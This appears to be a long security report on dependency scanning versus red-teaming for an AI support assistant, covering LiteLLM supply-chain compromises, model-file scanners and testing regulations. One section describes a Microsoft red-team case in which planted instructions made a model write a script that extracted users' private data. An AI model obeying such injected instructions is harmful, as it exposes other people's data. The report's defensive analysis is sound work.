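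Developers had released a fix for 68.9% of the flaws before disclosing them. A company that upgrades regularly would have removed many of these flaws before any scanner could report them. Another 28% got a fix only after disclosure, with a median wait of 25 days. The remaining 3.1% never got one, so the retailer would have to isolate or replace the affected packages.

### How far one flaw reaches

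A flaw in a popular package can affect many others, and most of their users have never heard of that package. In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) mapped 13,486 packages related to language models and the dependencies among them. They searched PyPI and npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, for words such as "chatbot" and "agent", and used a language model to help discard irrelevant results. When they checked 270 packages by hand, 94.8% of the classifications were right.

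Hu and colleagues found 180 flaws in these packages, far fewer than Liu's 890, largely because they left out general-purpose software and machine-learning packages unrelated to language models. They then traced each flaw through the map, layer by layer.

| Layer of the dependency tree | Mean packages affected | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 3 | 59 |
| 2 | 142.1 | 5 | 1,043 |
| 3 | 237.8 | 31 | 580 |
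| 4 | 54.1 | 82 | 82 |
| 5 | 13 | 17 | 17 |

The paper's summary gives the mean number of packages affected per flaw, which makes the typical flaw look much worse than it is. In the second layer, half of the flaws affected five packages or fewer, but a few in very popular packages raised the mean to 142. In the fourth and fifth layers, the median equals the maximum, so at least half of the flaws there affected the same number of packages, most likely because several of them are in the same package.

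One of the few large cases was CVE-2023-6730, a flaw in versions of transformers before 4.36.0 that could let a malicious file run code. It affected 1,336 packages. Hu and colleagues concede that a flawed package does no harm unless the software above it calls the flawed function, so these packages are only potentially at risk. The map also leaves out private applications at the end of these chains, such as the retailer's assistant. This is a reason for the retailer to watch the few packages that many others rely on and to include transitive dependencies in every scan.

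### Old mistakes in new software

Most published flaws in AI packages are mistakes that programmers have been making for decades. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 by searching for terms such as "llama" and "vllm". They judged that 35 of these had little to do with language models. The most common weaknesses were code injection (24 advisories), command injection (22) and unsafe loading of saved data (22), the problem with pickle files. They found no type of programming mistake unique to language-model software.

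GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a model is involved in an attack, so Shifat's team took a random sample of 100 relevant advisories and labelled them by hand with OWASP's risk categories. Supply-chain problems appeared in 44, excessive agency (giving a model more power than it needs) in 20, and prompt injection in 18. Because the sample is small, the true share for prompt injection could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 27%. The labels also depend on judgement, though two people labelled the advisories independently and mostly agreed.

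Thirty-seven of the advisories had more than one label, and some of these combine the subjects of both tests. In one, an attacker's prompt controls what the model passes to a tool, which runs it unchecked as a command. A scanner can identify the flawed package once GitHub has published the advisory. A red team that attacks the assistant's tools could find such a mistake earlier, and also in the retailer's own code.

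Advisories record only formally reported problems, but developers discuss many more in public. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million posts from GitHub and Hugging Face for *Securing the AI Supply Chain*. Only about 1% contained an obvious security word such as "vulnerability". A classifier trained on hand-labelled posts raised the total to 312,868 apparent security posts, or 14% of the collection, of which only 320 were linked to a CVE.

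The researchers then read a sample of 753 posts and sorted the problems and proposed solutions into four themes. One post can contain several problems and several solutions.

| Theme | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and packages | 339 | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Developers proposed nearly as many solutions as problems for outside packages and tools, where upgrading or replacing a package often works. They proposed few for models and almost none for data. This fits the difference between flaws that have a patch and flaws that don't, although a solution from one category can solve a problem in another. For example, developers proposed ordinary input checks against an attack that used altered images to fool a model.

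The totals are less reliable than they look. Nguyen and colleagues counted accidental failures as security problems, so the largest group, with 325 mentions, is incompatible software, which often just crashes. The classifier also included posts that weren't about security, about 13% of those they read. They removed these from the sample but couldn't remove similar posts from the full 312,868.

### Flagged models and the code that loads them

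Companies also publish lists of suspect models, and the same three researchers checked whether developers use models from one such list. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged by the security company Protect AI. They found 3,757 of the models in 5,040 repositories.

A scanner can flag a harmless model. Protect AI's scanners flag a model if its file could run code while loading, if its structure could hide a backdoor, or if it uses unsafe operations when it runs. A harmless model can have some of these features because its developer chose an old file format. Hugging Face also labels files, but few of its warnings are "unsafe" labels. When Qin and colleagues looked up 8,859 pickle-based files on Hugging Face, 5,840 had the label "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They treated all 21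 as harmless in their tests.

The flagged model that appeared most often on GitHub was one Hugging Face made for automated testing. The most popular model outside testing was a classifier that detects the mood of a text. It appeared in 449 repositories and 82 small web applications on Hugging Face. Other developers had adapted it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to the safetensors format.

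Nguyen and colleagues then studied how developers load flagged models, using 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories and leaving out test code. They used software to turn each file into a graph that traced the model's name through the code, and to search the graphs for recurring patterns. In the four basic patterns, developers passed the name straight to a loading function, stored it in a variable first, sent it through a function of their own, or loaded the model only under some condition. The conditions concerned practical matters, such as whether a copy was already on disk. None of the patterns included a check of the model file's origin or its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.

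This is good evidence that origin checks are uncommon, but it can't show that nobody makes them. The search was for frequent patterns, so it would miss a check that only a few developers had written. A company might also check models before they reach the code, for example when it copies them to an internal server.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for code that could trigger the specific weakness behind a flag. They found 554 places where the code seemed able to do so, 533 of which involved loading files that can run code. In 272 of these, the loading function had no protective setting. In the other 261, the developer had switched the protection off or left the setting out. The effect of leaving it out depends on the default in the installed version of the library, which can't always be worked out from the code. The researchers therefore describe their results as potential exposure, not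 evidence of attacks.

The retailer could do better than most of these developers with little work by recording the hash of the model file that it scanned and tested, then refusing to load any file with a different hash. This would stop somebody from swapping the file later, though it wouldn't show that the original was safe.

### How well scanners find flawed packages

*A Comparative Study of Vulnerability Reporting by Software Composition Analysis Tools* compared nine scanners on the same application, and they reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies, according to *Software Dark Matter* (2026). The longest list may also contain the most false alarms, so it isn't necessarily the best. To tell which scanner is most accurate, researchers need a set of packages whose flaws they already know.

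Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*, built a reference set of packages and their known flaws. They chose widely used packages from PyPI, npm and two other registries, took recent stable versions of each, and looked up the flaws affecting them in the OSV database. Because the results change as people add and correct advisories, the team also published a program that rebuilds the set. The method favours scanners that rely on OSV, since the reference set comes from the same database. It would penalise a scanner for correctly reporting a flaw missing from OSV.

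Mandl and colleagues also explain why two tools can give different results for the same advisory. If a flaw affects every version before 1.4.0, the pre-release 1.4.0-alpha.1 falls in that range, because the usual numbering rules place it before 1.4.0. Some tools report it, while others ignore pre-releases unless the advisory mentions them.

Matching by name causes bigger errors. Hu and colleagues first searched three vulnerability databases by the names of their packages' repositories. After they removed duplicates, 4,411 records remained, and 4,231 of these (96%) concerned other software, often with a similar name. A good scanner matches more carefully, but one that relied on names alone would make similar errors.

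Mistakes in a scanner's inventory also carry over into its results. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) tested tools that produce SBOMs on Python projects with known contents, and found that they were only moderately accurate at detecting packages, with one tool scoring 0%. Some projects list their dependencies in a file with an unusual name, such as "install.txt", which a tool may not recognise. Programs also import some packages under a different name from the one used to install them, such as "cv2" for OpenCV's Python package. *Software Dark Matter* reports that many popular container images include manually installed software, which common tools overlook.

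The retailer should worry more about a component missing from the inventory than about a wrong version number, because a missing component produces no warning, while a version error may still produce a finding that somebody can check. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) scores tools separately on finding each component and on reporting its exact version, which is a sensible way to compare products.

Even an accurate match can waste time if the program never reaches the flawed code. A false alarm rate therefore means little unless the tester says whether it counts wrong matches, unreachable code or both.

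The retailer can run a simple test of its own scanner. It can put an old package with a known flaw in a copy of its container image, add an outdated library inside another package, and see which of them the scanner reports. It should also try a second scanner that uses different data, since *Software Dark Matter* cites a recommendation against relying on a single scanner.

### How well scanners judge model files

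Scanners for model files often have no version number to look up, so they have to assess what the file would do. Qin and colleagues ran the three scanners introduced earlier on 685 harmless pickle-based files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result.

| Scanner | Files it managed to scan | Share of scanned files it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.5% | 0% |
| PickleScan | 98.4% | 22.8% |
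| Fickling | 99.6% | 99.4% |

ModelScan failed to scan almost a third of the files, which makes its perfect record less impressive. It also missed every malicious file that used the numbered-table trick described earlier. PickleScan caught all of those, and Fickling couldn't scan them. None of the three could scan a second group of malicious files, which were packed to mislead scanners.

Hugging Face combines several scanners and shows visitors the most severe label that any of them gives. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested these labels with harmless and malicious uploads, and reports that harmless models for the Keras framework were labeled "Unsafe" because they included a Lambda layer, which can hold custom code. Two malicious files in the Skops format were labeled "Safe", though none of the scanners supported that format. Visitors couldn't have told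 these files from ones that had passed a scan.

Another approach is to run a model in a controlled environment and watch what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) tested a tool of this kind, ModelShield, on 252 harmless and 84 supposedly malicious files. It raised no false alarms but caught only 47 of the malicious files. The tool may not be at fault for 26 of the 37 misses, because one file contained no malicious code, two depended on a missing file, and 23 did nothing harmful when they ran. Excluding those 26 files would raise the catch rate from 56% to 81%, but that calculation is generous because real malware may do nothing in a test and wait for a particular date or machine.

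The same files show how a scanner can score well for the wrong reasons. One competitor, DynaHug, caught every malicious file by flagging all 336 files in the set. Its developers had trained it on text-generation models, so it flagged everything else as suspicious. PickleBall, a restricted loader, got credit for blocking the mislabelled file that contained no malicious code, but only because it had no rules for the library involved. With only 84 malicious files, a few errors of this kind can change which tool scores best.

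Buyers should therefore ask for a model scanner's misses, false alarms and unfinished scans together.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

The lists of known flaws that scanners depend on are growing very fast. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The flaws are in software of every kind, and NIST no longer adds details to most of them.

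VulnCheck reports that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed. If the total doubles while the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from perhaps 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. The 1.4% may also be too low, because attackers may later target some flaws recorded in the autumn, and nobody can count attacks that went unnoticed. If the retailer fixed findings in random order, it would have to fix about 70 on average to remove one that attackers use, which is why the ranking scores matter.

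Finding flaws is also becoming much easier than getting them fixed. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public record of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). The review was critical of the project, and some of the reports may have been too recent for anyone to have acted on. But for each fix, someone has to confirm the flaw, write a patch, test it and publish a release, and many open-source packages have few people to do that work.

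Some flaws in AI packages also have no fix. When Shifat and colleagues collected advisories for these packages, 30 of the 162 for Python packages had no fix. A scanner would report those flaws correctly, but the retailer would have no fixed version to upgrade to.

Even when a fix exists, the projects that depend on the package have to adopt it. Liu and colleagues searched the 52 language-model projects for merged changes that mentioned security, and found changes that fixed a flaw in only nine projects. Of the 100 such changes, 79 upgraded a dependency, and most added one line and removed one. The search would have missed upgrades that didn't mention security, so nine is probably too low.

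Among developers who upgraded for security reasons, half did so within 11 days of the fixed release, and the slowest recorded upgrade took 502 days. The median excludes developers who never upgraded.

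## Incident reports and what each test would have caught

An incident report follows one break-in from start to finish, so it shows how attackers got into a system, which counts of flawed packages and slow upgrades don't. Readers can use it to judge whether a red team, a scan for known flaws or some other control would have stopped the attack, and how early. The answer can depend on whose system is tested. For example, a company that installs a package can scan it, but normally only the package's maintainers can have a red team attack the system that builds it.

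### An outdated video library at Microsoft

Microsoft's red team found an old copy of FFmpeg in an AI video service by attacking the service as a dishonest user would. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the testers scanned the services the application used, built a malicious m3u8 file, sent it in, and checked the reply for details of internal resources. An m3u8 file is a playlist, a text file listing the addresses from which a player should fetch the pieces of a video. If the software that reads the playlist doesn't restrict those addresses, an outsider can point the software at machines inside the company's network.

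A dependency scan could have found this flaw with much less work, because FFmpeg's known flaws are publicly recorded. But the scan would have produced only a version number and a severity score. Somebody would still have had to work out that the flaw was urgent, as the red team showed, because outsiders could send files to this copy of FFmpeg and its server could reach internal systems. Without that information, the finding might have waited in a long list alongside copies of FFmpeg that never open files from outsiders.

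The scan would also have had to recognise FFmpeg. If the library was hidden inside another package, like the image decoder in photofix, the scan would have reported no problem. The red team's attack would have worked whether or not the library was hidden.

Microsoft's update to FFmpeg removed the known flaw, and isolating the component limits the damage from the next flaw even before scanners can report it. The paper doesn't give the FFmpeg version, the CVE number or how long the old copy had been running, so outsiders can't calculate the exposure time or tell whether a scanner had already flagged the known flaw.

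### A poisoned scanner and two LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway package, the same kind of component as the gateway in the retailer's assistant. In March 2026 attackers reached it through Trivy, an Aqua Security tool that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM's build system, which automatically tests and packages new releases, ran Trivy as a security check.

On 19 March the group TeamPCP misused an account belonging to Aqua's automated tools to publish a malicious Trivy release, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). The group also altered 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, the add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the altered tags pointed to the malicious release, which stole credentials. A tag's owner can move it to different code, so a project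 that had asked for a specific older version of trivy-action could still have received the malicious code. Only a project that had pinned the add-on by the hash of its code could be sure of getting the version it had chosen.

LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the malicious version of Trivy, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). At the end of March, LiteLLM provisionally believed that the attackers had used stolen credentials to bypass its release process and upload packages directly to PyPI, according to its *Security Update* (2026). Version 1.82.7 appeared on 24 March at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes.

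LiteLLM version 1.82.7 hid its malicious code in the file that runs the gateway. Version 1.82.8 also added a startup file, which Python reads every time it starts, so the code ran even in programs that didn't use LiteLLM. The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web domain that imitated LiteLLM's. It also spread through clusters of machines managed with Kubernetes, a system for running containers, and installed permanent backdoors (The Decoder, *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*, 2026).

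Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the attack because the malware had a bug. Each Python process the malware started read the startup file and launched another, until his machine ran out of memory. He traced the crash to the newly installed package and published his findings, which reached several programming forums within an hour. Without the bug, the malware could have gone unnoticed for longer.

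A scan for known flaws on the morning of 24 March would have found nothing, since nobody had published an advisory about the two versions. The retailer's red team would have missed the problem too, because the assistant's answers wouldn't have changed. Two simpler controls would have worked. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its dependencies to exact versions, and customers who ran it were unaffected. The Decoder notes that neither version had a matching release on GitHub, so a company that refused PyPI releases without one would have rejected both.

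LiteLLM itself had more chances to stop the attack. Testers hired to attack the build system might have noticed that a malicious tool running there could steal the publishing credentials. The company could have run Trivy in a separate job without those credentials. If it had heard about the Trivy attack and replaced every credential in the build system during the five days before its own package was attacked, the stolen ones would have been useless.

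### What a scan can do afterwards

A scanner can match the malicious version numbers once somebody publishes them. By then the malware has sent the passwords away, so removing the package isn't enough. LiteLLM told anyone who had run either version to replace every secret on the affected machine.

Affected machines are hard to find because build systems often create a temporary machine, install packages on it and delete it a few minutes later. A scan of what is running today would miss it. LiteLLM published scripts that search the logs of past builds for the two affected versions. A company that stores an SBOM for every build could check its products for the same versions, though an SBOM of the finished product may leave out tools that ran only during the build.

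HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a responder's account, stresses that the attack reached far beyond the people who had installed LiteLLM on purpose. Many affected companies had never chosen the package, which frameworks for building AI agents, for instance, can bring in as a transitive dependency.

A good inventory can also show that a company is unaffected by an attack. In May 2026 the security company Aikido found malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of them Mistral AI's Python package. LiteLLM could tell its users that its software did not expose them, because its code contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs that package.

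Estimates of the damage in March are rough. The security company CloudSEK estimated that about 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines were affected, but it described these figures as reconstructed exposure that still needed independent checks. Hudson Rock linked a stolen 153 GB archive to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. The two totals nearly agree, but they may rest on some of the same stolen data. Neither is a count of companies that attackers broke into, because a company's domain can appear in such an archive if one employee's laptop held a password.

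### The flaw in the safe version

After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin the package to a known safe version, such as 1.82.6. That version had no malware, but it contained an accidental flaw that nobody had yet published.

Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Update*, describe the flaw, CVE-2026-42208, which allowed SQL injection in the code that checks customers' access keys. An outsider reported it through the company's bug bounty programme, which pays people who find flaws. It affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 and was fixed in 1.83.7. A retailer that pinned version 1.82.6 in March and never updated it would have been protected from the malicious releases but open to this flaw.

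A dependency scan was the right tool here. Once LiteLLM had published its advisory, any scanner with that data could match the retailer's version to the affected range and recommend an upgrade. The advisory existed only because a person had attacked the software and reported what happened, so bug bounties and red teams are a source of the lists that scanners rely on.

Avoiding new releases can also delay fixes. After McMahon discovered the malware at FutureSearch, the company got into the habit of staying a release or two behind. A later problem with its billing data lasted longer because the fix was in a newer version (FutureSearch, 2026).

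### An unrevoked key and the October release

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October 2026, this time through its official release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's final account. It focuses on access tokens, strings of characters that a program presents instead of a password.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What could have stopped the attack there |
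|---|---|---|
| 27 May | Staff published a file containing the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. They removed the file but never revoked the key. | Revoking the key |
| 10 October | The attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the company's account. | Giving the platform a token with narrow rights |
| 10–21 October | The attacker ran code in the company's build system and stole the tokens of two engineers. | Restricting which secrets a build can read |
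| Week of 21 October | Staff loosened a rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. | Keeping the rule, though an owner's token could have removed it |
| 21 October, 11:39 UTC | The attacker published version 1.107.0, using one engineer's token to start the release and another to approve it. | Checking which source code the release came from |

Staff noticed the leaked key quickly in May and identified it as one to revoke, but it still worked 136 days later. Removing the file gave little protection, since anyone could have copied the key while it was public.

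The platform needed a GitHub token so that AI agents could propose changes to the company's code. Staff had given it a token that belonged to an owner of the whole GitHub account and wasn't limited to proposing changes. GitHub asks owners to reconfirm their identity before some sensitive actions, but tokens of this kind skip that step.

LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish a release, and the company signed its container images so that users could check they came from LiteLLM. The attacker first tried to get a change to the release system approved in the normal way and failed. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the system build from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real BerriAI/litellm.

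Signing shows that LiteLLM's own system produced a file, and that system did produce the malicious release, so the signature was genuine. However, researchers at the security company Socket found that the build records for the container image named the false repository as the source. An installation process that compared that name with the expected one would have given the user a reason to reject the image.

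### Two hours on PyPI

*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the October malware also ran whenever Python started. Checking for the bad version with pip, Python's installation tool, would set it off, since pip is a Python program. Users had to delete the malicious files without starting Python before they could safely run their usual checks. A scanner written in Python and installed beside the package would also have triggered the malware, though many scanners are written in other languages.

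Several security firms spotted the release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). These firms examine new packages for suspicious behaviour, which doesn't require an advisory. LiteLLM's staff learned of the release only shortly before 13:00 UTC, more than an hour after it appeared. PyPI froze it at 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20, partly because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to that registry.

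These times give a rough idea of how likely an ordinary company was to install the malware. A company that rebuilt its software once a day at a random time, always taking the newest version, had about a 3% chance of installing it in March, when the packages were live for 40 minutes, and about a 7% chance in October, when PyPI offered the bad release for 104 minutes. A company that rebuilt every hour would almost certainly have installed it in October. A company with pinned versions had no such risk, however often it built, unless somebody changed the pin that morning.

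Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that people and programs downloaded the release about 49,000 times. Within hours the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could reach. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the owner's expense. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police had charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack, but the October attacker was still unidentified.

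### An explanation that changed in two days

LiteLLM first explained the October attack differently. On the day of the attack, the company found an unfamiliar user account on its internal LiteLLM deployment, which was open to the internet. It suspected that the attacker had got in through a recently patched flaw. It also thought the GitHub tokens had come from that deployment's logs, because Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code sometimes includes a user's token in text that LiteLLM records.

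The final account two days later attributed the attack to the leaked master key. The attacker didn't need a flaw in the software and could have got in even if the platform had been fully patched. If the earlier account of a software flaw had been right, a scan of LiteLLM's own servers could have listed the flaw and a prompt upgrade might have prevented the attack. The October attack would then have been a strong argument for dependency scanning.

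LiteLLM left its first post online with a notice that parts of it were wrong. Anyone compiling statistics from the first day's news would probably have classified the attack as a case of unpatched software.

Red-teaming might have helped if the testers had assumed that somebody already held the master key. They would have checked what the key gave access to and could have found the owner's token in the platform. Attacking the platform's AI model with prompts would have been less useful, since the attacker didn't need to manipulate a model to take the token.

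Since then LiteLLM has stopped signing releases with a stored key, starting with a test version in November. This removes the risk of that key leaking, but a hijacked release system could still sign whatever it built. The company has also worked with Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, to harden its software, according to LiteLLM's 23 November post.

### Hidden instructions that exposed private data

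None of these LiteLLM attacks depended on a model's behaviour, but one of Microsoft's operations did. Planted instructions made a model write a script that called an application's internal functions and extracted users' private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues have used prompt injection in several other operations to change a model's behaviour or extract data.

A dependency scan would have found nothing there, as long as the application's packages were up to date. The functions belonged to the application and did what their programmers intended. The weakness came from letting the model choose when to call them. A scan can find prompt injection flaws in published packages when those flaws have their own advisories, like some of those that Shifat's team labelled.

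A red team could have found the attack, but only by testing the whole application. Testers with access only to the model couldn't have learned that the application would run a script the model wrote, or that such a script could reach other people's data.

The best defence would have been to limit what the script could do. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that a model given both untrusted text and private information will reveal the information. On that assumption, the application should run generated code in isolation and give it only the current user's data. The hidden instructions might still work, but they would expose much less.

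This case comes from a test, so it shows only what an attacker could have done. Clear public accounts of real prompt injection attacks are rarer, probably in part because teams work hard to defend against them, as OWASP says. Another reason is that anyone can download a malicious package and take it apart, whereas an email with hidden instructions normally stays in the victim's mailbox and the model's private logs.

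### Risks that testing creates

Trivy is the clearest example of a security test that gave an attacker access. A dependency scanner has to read a company's software, and companies often run it in the build system alongside the credentials for publishing releases, where a malicious version can steal them. The retailer should treat its scanner as a dependency, pin it by its hash, and run it where it can read the software without access to those credentials.

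Vendors that do red-teaming can create similar risks. In *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, published on 11 August 2026, Ofonagoro (2026) wrote that incidents at the three companies reportedly involved one outside testing vendor. Ofonagoro treats the incidents as evidence that relying on a third party is risky and that tests are hard to contain.

If two incidents involve the same vendor, that is weak evidence that the vendor was at fault. Large AI developers may hire from a fairly small group of specialist firms, so any two incidents could easily have a vendor in common. But the overlap would matter even if each incident had a different cause, because a firm that tests several developers' models is an attractive target. It may have access to unreleased models, versions with their guardrails off, and lists of attacks that still work.

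Containment matters because a test is meant to provoke harmful behaviour. An agent with hacking tools could do serious damage if its test environment were connected to the internet. The safe copy and the rules of engagement described earlier reduce this risk, and an outside team should also get accounts that expire when the work ends.

In a separate incident in March 2026, LiteLLM found that one of its logging features could copy customers' access keys into logs in readable form. This happened when a company's own guardrail, a filter that checks requests to the model, returned the whole request in its result. The model's answers were unaffected, so a red team that judged only the answers would have missed the leak. Testers could have caught it by sending a request with a fake key and searching the logs for that key.

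### Incidents and controls compared

The table compares the incidents with the controls that could have caught them. It covers the two LiteLLM attacks separately for companies that installed the package and for LiteLLM itself.

| Incident | Red-teaming | Scan for known flaws | Other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's video service | Found the flaw and showed its effect | Yes, if the scanner could identify FFmpeg | Isolating FFmpeg |
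| LiteLLM in March, for companies that installed it | No | Not until an advisory appeared | Exact pins; rejecting releases that GitHub doesn't have |
| LiteLLM in March, for LiteLLM | Perhaps, by attacking the build system | Only if a warning about Trivy arrived in time | Pinning Trivy by hash; keeping publishing credentials away from it |
| LiteLLM in October, for companies that installed it | No | Not until an advisory appeared | Exact pins; checking the recorded source; monitoring of new packages |
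| LiteLLM in October, for LiteLLM | Perhaps, by starting with a stolen key | No | Revoking the key; a token with narrow rights |
| SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM | An outsider found it through the bug bounty | Yes, once the advisory was out | Upgrading regularly |
| Private data taken by prompt injection at Microsoft | Found the attack | No | Isolating generated code; limiting the data it can reach |
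| Incidents linked to one testing vendor | Testing was part of the reported risk | Unlikely | Isolated test systems; limited, temporary access for testers |

A scan for known flaws would have caught the two accidental flaws, in FFmpeg and in LiteLLM's key check, and it would have been the easiest way for a company to learn of them. It missed both malicious releases while they were live. Red-teaming an AI application found the prompt injection, but it wouldn't have protected a retailer from either LiteLLM attack. Pinning exact versions would have helped against both malicious releases, and it takes little effort, provided that someone keeps updating the pins.

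### Limits of case reports

These cases are a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. Two attacks on one popular package in seven months show that such attacks are possible, but PyPI holds more than 600,000 packages, and most never appear in the news. Microsoft published five case studies from more than 80 operations, chosen to illustrate its lessons.

If a company scans its software, upgrades FFmpeg and avoids an attack as a result, it has no incident to report. Incident reports therefore make scanning look less useful than it is and overrepresent unusual attacks that got past it.

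Many of these reports also come from writers with something to sell or defend. Snyk, BoostSecurity, Wiz, Socket and Aikido sell security products or services, and a frightening attack is good advertising for them. LiteLLM wrote the most detailed account of its own failure. The account is unusually frank about the key, but outsiders can't check much of it, partly because the attacker deleted some of the build records.

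Attacks also account for only a small part of software problems. LiteLLM's public list has 17 incident reports, most about ordinary bugs. In July, for example, a change to how the gateway passed on instructions doubled or tripled some customers' daily spending. In September, a customer's servers crashed repeatedly after a small change made the gateway use far too much memory. Neither red-teaming nor a scan for known flaws is designed to catch such mistakes, and a company that installs every security fix immediately will sometimes install a new bug too.

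Hindsight makes these controls look more effective than they would have been. A real team would have had dozens of systems to choose from and perhaps two weeks, so it might not have started with LiteLLM's agent platform. LiteLLM's own staff had already found the leaked key in May, so a test that found it again would have helped only if somebody had then revoked it.

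## How often to run each test

LiteLLM's leaked master key worked for 136 days. A company that searched for leaked keys once a year would have had about a 37% chance of searching during that time, and one that searched every 90 days would certainly have done so. Each search would have cost money and might still have missed the key. Regulators have set testing intervals for some kinds of system. Few of their rules apply to a support assistant, but the retailer can use those intervals as a starting point.

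### Rules for AI developers and software makers

The clearest legal duty to red-team is in the EU's AI Act. Its *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, but sets no interval. The wording hasn't changed since the EU adopted the Act, according to the annotated copy *Article 55*.

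A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories commit to sending the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act. They can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it is about as safe as a model they have already assessed. Before putting a deliberately changed model on the market, they have to finish a full new risk assessment. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Code's drafters expected these duties to cover only 5 to 15 companies, and the retailer isn't one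 of them because it only downloaded its model.

The Act also regulates high-risk systems, such as software that helps choose whom to hire. Developers must test these systems before selling them, and during development as appropriate. In 2026 the European Union postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For most systems on the market before those dates, the rules will apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A customer-service assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk.

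The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to list the components of their products in an SBOM, test the products' security regularly and fix flaws without delay. The law doesn't define "regularly". Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn the authorities after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. The retailer sells no software, but it should hear about such flaws sooner if its suppliers comply.

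### Rules for card payments and banks

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card data, requires vulnerability scans every three months and a penetration test every year. Companies must repeat both after a significant change and install critical patches within a month. This is the rule most likely to apply to the retailer if the refund tool connects to systems that handle card data.

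The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and its technical standards require banks, insurers and other financial firms to scan the systems behind their critical functions every week and test them every year. Firms that authorities select must also undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. These tests are red-teaming in the older sense of the word, with testers imitating real attackers on live systems.

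### US federal deadlines

Until 2026, CISA's rules set the same schedule for fixing every flaw in the KEV catalogue, according to ComplianceHub (2026). CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), which binds civilian federal agencies, instead bases the deadline on whether outsiders can reach the system over a public network, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate every step of the attack, and whether a successful attack gives them total or only partial control. CISA publishes its answers to the last three for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out whether outsiders can reach the system.

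The table condenses the 16 combinations set out in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

| The flaw and the system | Neither automatable nor total control | Automatable only | Total control only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next major upgrade | 60 days | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
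| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, and check for a break-in |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days, and check for a break-in | 3 days, and check for a break-in |

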